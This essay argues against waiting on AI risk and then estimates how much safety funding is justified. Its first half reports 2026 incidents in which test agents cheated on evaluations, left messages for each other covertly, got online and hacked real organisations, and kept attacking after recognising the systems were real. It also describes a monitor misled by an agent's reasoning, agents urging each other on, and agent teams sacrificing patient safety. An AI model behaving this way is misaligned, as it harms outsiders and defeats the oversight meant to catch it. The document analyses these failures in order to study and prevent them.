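In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Robin Hanson uses the example of a taxi firm to show why people could deal with AI failures as they appear. If the firm hired an AI to do its scheduling and the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it.

Hanson accepts that an AI in charge of a whole firm or an army could do a lot of damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But people have long had to deal with managers and generals who stop obeying, and he thinks competition and the other usual defences are good enough. He adds that liability insurance can compensate bystanders.

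A taxi that doesn't come is about the easiest failure to deal with. The passenger complains within minutes, only one firm has the problem, and another taxi can take them home. An accident could be much worse if nobody noticed it, if it happened everywhere at once, or if nobody could undo it. None of that requires AI to improve itself, and in 2026 several accidents went unnoticed for days or months.

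### The break-ins of 2026

In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The companies were testing how well the agents could hack, without the safeguards they put on released models.

OpenAI's incident began with AI agents cheating on a test of 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They weren't supposed to communicate or use the internet, but they left each other messages in a shared internal service and found ways to get online. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

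The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found it.

OpenAI missed two earlier chances to stop this. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the next problem didn't understand how much this mattered. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but after they restarted the tests the agents were soon leaving messages again.

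Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week. The company had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

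OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. A partner had built hacking exercises that should have had no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude attacked real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the attacks.

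In September Anthropic added a fourth case and withdrew part of its first account. In July it had written that Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation, but it now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When researchers reran part of the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

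The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, had a similar incident. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the worst attack was an attempt to insert harmful code into open-source software. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

| Test | What the agents did | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Broke into Hugging Face and an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 |
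| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | Anthropic's July review |
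| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR |
| UK AI Security Institute | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs | The institute found it and contained it within about an hour |

OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first evidence, and later agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

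OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission asked for more information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The EU's AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

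### One mistake, many copies

Anthropic ran the exercise with the fictional company four times, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company every time. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same mistake, whereas four people might have made different ones.

Suppose a million households use the same AI to manage their medicines, and a new drug comes onto the market. If a million human carers each had an independent 1% chance of getting the dose wrong, about 10,000 patients would be harmed, and hospitals could probably treat them. If the shared AI has a 1% chance of getting the dose wrong, there is a 1% chance that all million patients are harmed, and otherwise none are. The average is still 10,000, but no health service could treat a million poisonings in a week.

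Copies can also cause trouble when they all make a choice that would be sensible for only one of them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each sent a job to one of two services. The first could complete six jobs and the second could complete two, so if all nine agents chose the first, only six jobs would get done instead of eight. Groups of agents from five models wasted capacity when they all saw the same record of past success. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste, but giving the whole group the same number led to much worse results for two of the models.

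The same problem could affect AI systems that check other AI systems. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor was itself a Claude model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether another company's model would have done better.

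### When everyone leaves it to someone else

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

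The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice.

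Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models.

The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help because other people are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each programmer had instructions for one part, and models learn in training to follow instructions closely. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to 4 once the researchers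 accounted for differences in testing, discovering and fixing.

The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On average, this made teams slightly safer than single agents. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat.

The explanation fit a second task less well. When the agents recommended news articles and had to avoid spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The study also used only Claude models, and one of them judged the agents' behavior. But the remedy takes little effort, so a company could reasonably adopt it before anyone knows whether the explanation is right.

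Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents with a shared goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve. In 77 scenarios, the agents had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or the last slots before a software release. The study compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users.

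The single agent did better than the teams in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When the facts about each patient's condition arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the single agent 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time.

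Specific instructions largely solved this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and make the booking before ending the call. Across all clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For group orders, the best fix was to stop an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Each setting needed a different remedy, and some remedies, such as a team leader, may not be available when strangers' agents meet on the open internet.

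Agents can also make each other bolder. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's system, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, but the others continued.

### Faults that appear when conditions change

AI systems learn from a limited range of situations, so a flaw in what they learn can stay hidden until the situation changes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a game-playing system that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which protected it from the monsters. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept wasting time on shields. Nobody watching it in the first world could have told whether it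 was collecting shields for protection or had simply learned to pick them up.

The same thing happened with higher stakes in Anthropic's exercises. Attacking everything within reach was the model's job when all the targets were fictional, but this fault became dangerous once somebody left the internet connected. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits.

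Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so it's hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Such tests can also cover only the changes in conditions that somebody has thought of.

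### Systems that are hard to switch off

Someone who notices a fault may still keep using the system because stopping would be too disruptive. OpenAI's pause after the July incident is a mild example of such disruption. The company reports significant costs and delays to its research, but nobody outside it relied on those training runs day to day.

Suppose all the taxi firms in a city replace their human dispatchers with AI schedulers. Five years later, one firm learns that its scheduler has been giving drivers too little rest. It could switch the AI off, but then nobody would know how to send out the cars. Its rivals' schedulers might have the same fault. The firm would probably keep the system running while it looked for a fix, and tired drivers would stay on the road.

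Handing work back to people gets harder if the work speeds up. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will consist only of AI agents, because the agents will be faster or cheaper than people. A person can't take over from thousands of agents that negotiate with each other every second.

AI could also gain power without being much cleverer than people if people come to depend on it. Bales and colleagues point out that people may hand over control because the systems are useful, as when armies let AI fly drones. They add that software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely capable systems could be powerful if they cooperated.

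### Would the taxi firm notice?

Hanson is right about a large class of accidents. If a failure is visible, affects one user at a time and does damage that people can repair or pay for, noticing it and replacing the system is usually enough. Even the 2026 incidents partly support him. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour. Other companies could learn from the disclosures, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's.

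But the taxi firm notices only what its customers complain about. They would report a missing car at once, but they might not complain about a scheduler that overworks drivers, since it might get them home faster and so win the firm more business. Harm can go unnoticed for a long time even when the victims are technology companies. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, although it had the records all along.

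Replacing a system also works only if people replace the part that caused the problem. OpenAI noticed the crash in early July and rebuilt the service that had failed, but the agents' behaviour had caused the crash, so the problem came back within days.

If a fault affects every firm at once, there may be no unaffected system to switch to. Liability insurance also provides less protection, because insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. If the damage is irreversible, detecting it can only help prevent further harm. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make stolen data secret again, and compensation can't bring back a patient who died of sepsis after a hospital sent them home because of a program's error.

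Hanson also argues that he needn't worry much about someone else losing control of their AI, as long as they can pay for the damage. That's reasonable for a car crash, but not for an accident that costs more than the company responsible and its insurers own, because they have too little reason to prevent damage they can't fully pay for. No known AI accident has come close to costing that much.

### What today's accidents can teach

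These incidents justify some research on AI accidents even without a forecast of future AI capabilities. Companies already run large numbers of agents, the agents have harmed outsiders, and better monitoring would help this year. Even someone certain that smarter-than-human AI will never arrive should want to know why teams of agents miss sepsis cases.

Lessons from accidents with weak AI may not apply to much stronger systems, and *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they mostly won't. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers don't understand their systems nearly as well, so they may train away the visible behaviour without finding its cause.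 People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI, for example that the AI should have been cleverer.

The investigations of 2026 were more thorough than this comparison suggests. OpenAI traced much of what happened to causes that included impossible tasks and training that had rewarded cheating. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even though extra alignment training seemed to reduce it. A developer that can reduce a fault without knowing its cause can't be confident that the fault won't return in a stronger model.

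The sepsis study also gives a reason not to extrapolate. The most capable model had the largest gap between the team and the single agent on one task and the smallest on the other, so nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. If a treacherous turn is possible, the most dangerous systems might not cause any small accidents that people could learn from.

Some lessons are more likely to last than others. The 82% figure for Mythos 5 describes one model in one simulation, and will soon be mostly of historical interest. Rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test don't depend on how the AI works, so they could still be useful in 2040. But they will help only if people can still detect a problem and stop the system before it does irreversible harm.

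## How much effort does the case justify?

Even Robin Hanson, who argues for waiting, thinks the problem justifies some effort now. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that AI will be such a big part of the world that it will eventually deserve a fair bit of effort, but that it was probably too early for most of it. According to *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, he would have a few people worldwide working on AGI safety, mostly by following developments. The post agrees that there will be far more to do later, but lists questions that people can already study, such as whether to build AI that pursues explicit goals or AI that only helps and answers questions.

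Hanson and his critics disagree mainly about how much effort is justified. Having a few people keep watch might cost a few million dollars a year, while some economic estimates of justified spending run to hundreds of billions.

Hanson also thinks people who study the future should explore each scenario roughly in proportion to its probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences, and that AI risk gets far too much of their attention. That complaint depends on his late dates for AI's arrival, though. Someone who accepts his rule but shares Toby Ord's median date of 2038 should want AI to get a large share.

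### One per cent of the economy

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this arithmetic and compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

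His main calculation makes these assumptions:

- If nobody spends anything on prevention, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

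With these numbers, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
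| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

If the danger comes later, the justified spending is a smaller share of GDP each year but a larger total, from about 1.6 years' worth of GDP over ten years to about two years' worth over twenty. The model assumes steady spending from now on, so it doesn't show whether it would be wiser to wait for better knowledge.

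The best amount to spend can also be zero. In the main calculation, people would pay about 0.6 of a year's income to eliminate the removable risk. Jones multiplies this by the number of years of spending (10) and by the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5). People should spend nothing if the result is below 1. Here it is 3, but it would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

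Nobody knows the right inputs for the model, so Jones ran it ten million times with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the runs, spending nothing was best in 33%, and spending something in between was best in less than 2%.

This all-or-nothing pattern seems to come from Jones's assumption about the returns to spending. In his model, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth, so if the first isn't worth spending, none is. Cotton-Barratt assumed steeply diminishing returns, under which the first researchers achieve far more than later ones, and a small programme can be worthwhile even if a huge one isn't.

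One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, and it is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on safety research. But if a government slowed AI down, the lost benefits could easily cost that much, just as most of the cost of Covid-19 was economic activity that people gave up. The risk Jones considers also includes deliberate misuse, such as engineered viruses, so only part of the spending would go towards preventing accidents.

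His calculation makes a strong case that, if spending works, a risk of about 1% deserves much more than a few observers, but it provides no evidence that spending works.

### Spend the money or let it grow?

A charitable funder with a fixed sum faces a different problem from a government, because money it doesn't spend this year can earn interest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models one funder that controls all of a community's money for AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, or influence over the companies that build AI. Both lose value over time, and each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before.

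The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year, were roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The community was spending at most 3% at the time. If the problem is hard and AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have much chance at all. If AI is far away, early spending on a hard problem makes little difference, and it is better to save.

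Cook and Corlouer also compared their best schedules with spending a steady 4% a year. The best schedule raised the chance of success, relative to steady spending, by 12–39% with a median AI arrival of 2030 and by 2–12% with a median of 2050. So a funder that isn't sure of the date loses more by spending too slowly if AI comes early than if it comes late.

In the model, the prospect of a clear warning shortly before AGI raised the best rate of early spending, though one might expect it to lead a funder to save more.

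These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer thought this was probably its biggest weakness, especially for late arrival dates.

Another input, the assumption that the community's money was growing by 20% a year, went wrong almost immediately. Of the $32.3 billion counted across all its causes, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The collapse showed that funders can also lose money they save for later.

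Michael Dickens used a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and reached lower figures. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is necessary, and invest the rest. Everyone dies if donors haven't funded enough research when AGI arrives; otherwise, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

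In this model, donors should spend nothing yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade. Within a few decades of the median date for its arrival, they should spend about 3% of their capital a year, or 5% if the median is only ten years away. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the gap between the two models probably comes from how each treats money left over when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for it, while Dickens's donors still value it. An earlier version of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and its best spending rates were much higher, sometimes 100% of the budget in a decade.

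Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years.

When a reader asked Dickens what would happen if the scarce resource was people instead of money, he tried an example in which recruiting and training gave a 20% yearly return, the field had 1% of the labour it would need, and the median date for AI's arrival was 2050. The best plan was for everyone to recruit and train until 2050, and then to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. If AI arrived in 2045, nobody would have done any research. This is an extreme version of Ord's 2014 advice, and a good reason not to follow a simple model too literally.

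Dickens wrote that his model was certainly wrong but might still be right in the ways that matter. He thought it more likely than not that funders should be spending faster than they were.

### One funder among many

Both models describe someone who controls the whole budget. A real funder controls only part of it, so their best choice depends on what other funders do, which makes this a problem in game theory.

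Suppose two funders have $10 billion between them, and the best plan is to spend 12% of the total, or $1.2 billion, this year. If the larger funder has $8 billion and is already spending $1.2 billion, the smaller one should save all its money this year. Spending 12% of its own $2 billion would put the total $240 million over the best amount. But if each funder saves because it expects the other to spend, neither will spend anything.

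A grant can also change what others do. If the smaller funder supports a project that the larger one would have supported, its grant in effect pays for whatever the larger funder does with the money saved. If a charity pays for safety tests that an AI company would have run itself, the company may keep the money it saves. A model that included all these reactions would be much harder to solve, and its answer would depend on guesses about other people's plans.

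This objection is weaker for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which will probably provide more than half of charitable spending on AI safety in 2026 and can therefore partly set the field's total budget. A donor with $1 million should ignore the percentages and look for good projects that the big funders have missed.

### The field in 2026

The AI safety field in 2014 was close to Hanson's handful of watchers. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, two organisations did almost all the work that year and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

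The charitable funding estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though they count some grants twice and include projections for the rest of the year. They leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
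| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving reports a 2025 total of $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million.

This year's $1.8 billion is well above even Cook and Corlouer's highest figure in dollars, which was 35% of the $4 billion they assumed was available for AI risk in 2022. Whether it is also higher as a share of capital is less clear, because the capital has grown too. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets that could go to many causes. If a tenth of that were meant for AI safety, spending 5% of that tenth each year would come to $1.85 billion, almost exactly what the field is getting.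 One per cent of American GDP would be about 160 times as much.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical research at AI safety organisations, and about 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical work. These figures miss many academics and Chinese groups. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. However, *Safety's rounding error* also notes that nobody has defined what counts as safety work.

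This growth lowers the value of one more researcher. Wiblin's 2015 estimate of one chance in 17,000 per person implied a field of about 25 people. If the field now has 1,100 people, and each person's contribution shrinks in proportion, the chance falls to about one in 730,000. But raising his 10% chance of superintelligence within a century to 80% brings it back up to about one in 90,000, roughly a fifth of his original estimate.

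One chance in 90,000 of saving eight billion lives equals about 90,000 lives saved on average. If Wiblin was a hundred times too optimistic about what research can achieve, the average falls to 900, which would still be an extraordinary result for one career. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the field's growth alone hasn't removed the case for joining it.

A new researcher also has to do work that would not otherwise get done. Fellowships for new safety researchers will probably train at least 2,000 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone who takes a place that an equally good applicant would have filled adds very little.

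Some jobs are much harder to fill. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal for Coefficient Giving from spring 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a good candidate declines, the money usually goes unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this because he could name five organisations able to make good use of another $10 million each. The reply was that some organisations want other donors, some could use the money but not well enough to beat other grants, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at them. A recruiter has an obvious interest in making a job sound important, but if money really is going unspent for lack of grantmakers, additional donations would help much less than a year of work by the right person.

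### What early work costs

Money and people that go into AI safety can't go to other causes. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000. The $1.8 billion that funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 could save 360,000 people. To do as much good for people alive today, spending it on AI safety would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about one in 22,000. That doesn't seem very hard to achieve with a year's work by the entire field. But another $1.8 billion would have to lower the chance by the same amount again, and it would pay for projects that funders had ranked lower.

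So far, the growth of AI safety hasn't left other causes short of money. GiveWell, which finds highly cost-effective programmes for donors to fund, committed $418 million in 2025 and is likely to approach or pass $1 billion this year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants for both global health and AI.

Early warnings can also damage credibility, as Hanson and Ord both fear. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If none exists by the start of 2028, a minister who repeated that date may be reluctant to speak up again in 2035, when the danger could be much closer.

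People may not call the warnings silly if AI keeps getting more impressive every year. But they might instead get used to AI that is powerful, useful and apparently harmless, and decide that the warnings were a false alarm.

This risk comes mainly from announcing dates, though, which most accident research doesn't require. Advocates can reduce it by giving probabilities and by saying in advance that smarter-than-human AI may well take longer. A funder that expands because it expects such AI soon takes a similar risk with the organisations it supports, which could face deep cuts if the AI is late and donors lose interest. Coefficient Giving says most of its work would be worth doing even then.

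The third drawback is the most serious, because safety work can make the danger arrive sooner. Training on human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into popular products. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Some critics also regret money given directly to companies. One reader of the grantmaking appeal wrote that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

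If a project brings smarter-than-human AI forward by a month, everyone else working on safety has one month less to work. For a field of 1,100 people, that is a loss of about 92 person-years. To make up for it, a three-person project lasting two years would have to be more than fifteen times as valuable as typical safety work of the same size.

Most safety projects probably speed AI up by much less than a month, if at all. For example, a test that detects whether a model is hiding its reasoning does little to make the model more capable. A method that stops coding agents from cheating makes them easier to sell, but this gives companies their own reasons to pay for such work, so charitable funders can usually leave it to them.

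### Is safety worth less in a dangerous world?

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher chance of extinction can be a reason to spend less on preventing it when most of the value at stake lies in the distant future. If the risk stays high century after century, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human existence is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction:

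Expected value of the future = value of one century × (1 − risk per century) ÷ risk per century

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

If people can lower the risk in this century only, cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The first cut raises the chance of survival by ten times as much, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%.

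The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a while and then falls to a very low level. Surviving the dangerous period would then open up a very long future. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. With a 20% risk per century during that period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth:

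| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

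Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Humanity might become wiser, but he sees no sign of a change large enough to make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Richer societies might choose to spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued. But countries tend to leave global problems for others to solve, and new technology could create dangers faster than safety spending reduces them.

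He deliberately leaves out the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. If people learn to align very capable AI, they may be able to use it to make the next generation of AI safe and to guard against pandemics and war. A lasting fall in risk is therefore more plausible for AI accidents than for most other dangers. Such a fall is still far from certain, because people could use aligned AI to build new weapons, and each new design could bring new alignment problems.

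Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that safety work is astronomically valuable because of the trillions of people who might live later. It has little effect on Jones's calculation, which counts only people alive today. A lasting 20% risk per century would take less than two years off the life expectancy of someone with forty years left, so saving that person now would be worth almost as much as it would be without that risk. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend still rises with the danger, from 8.3% at a 0.5% risk to 23.2% at a 2% risk.
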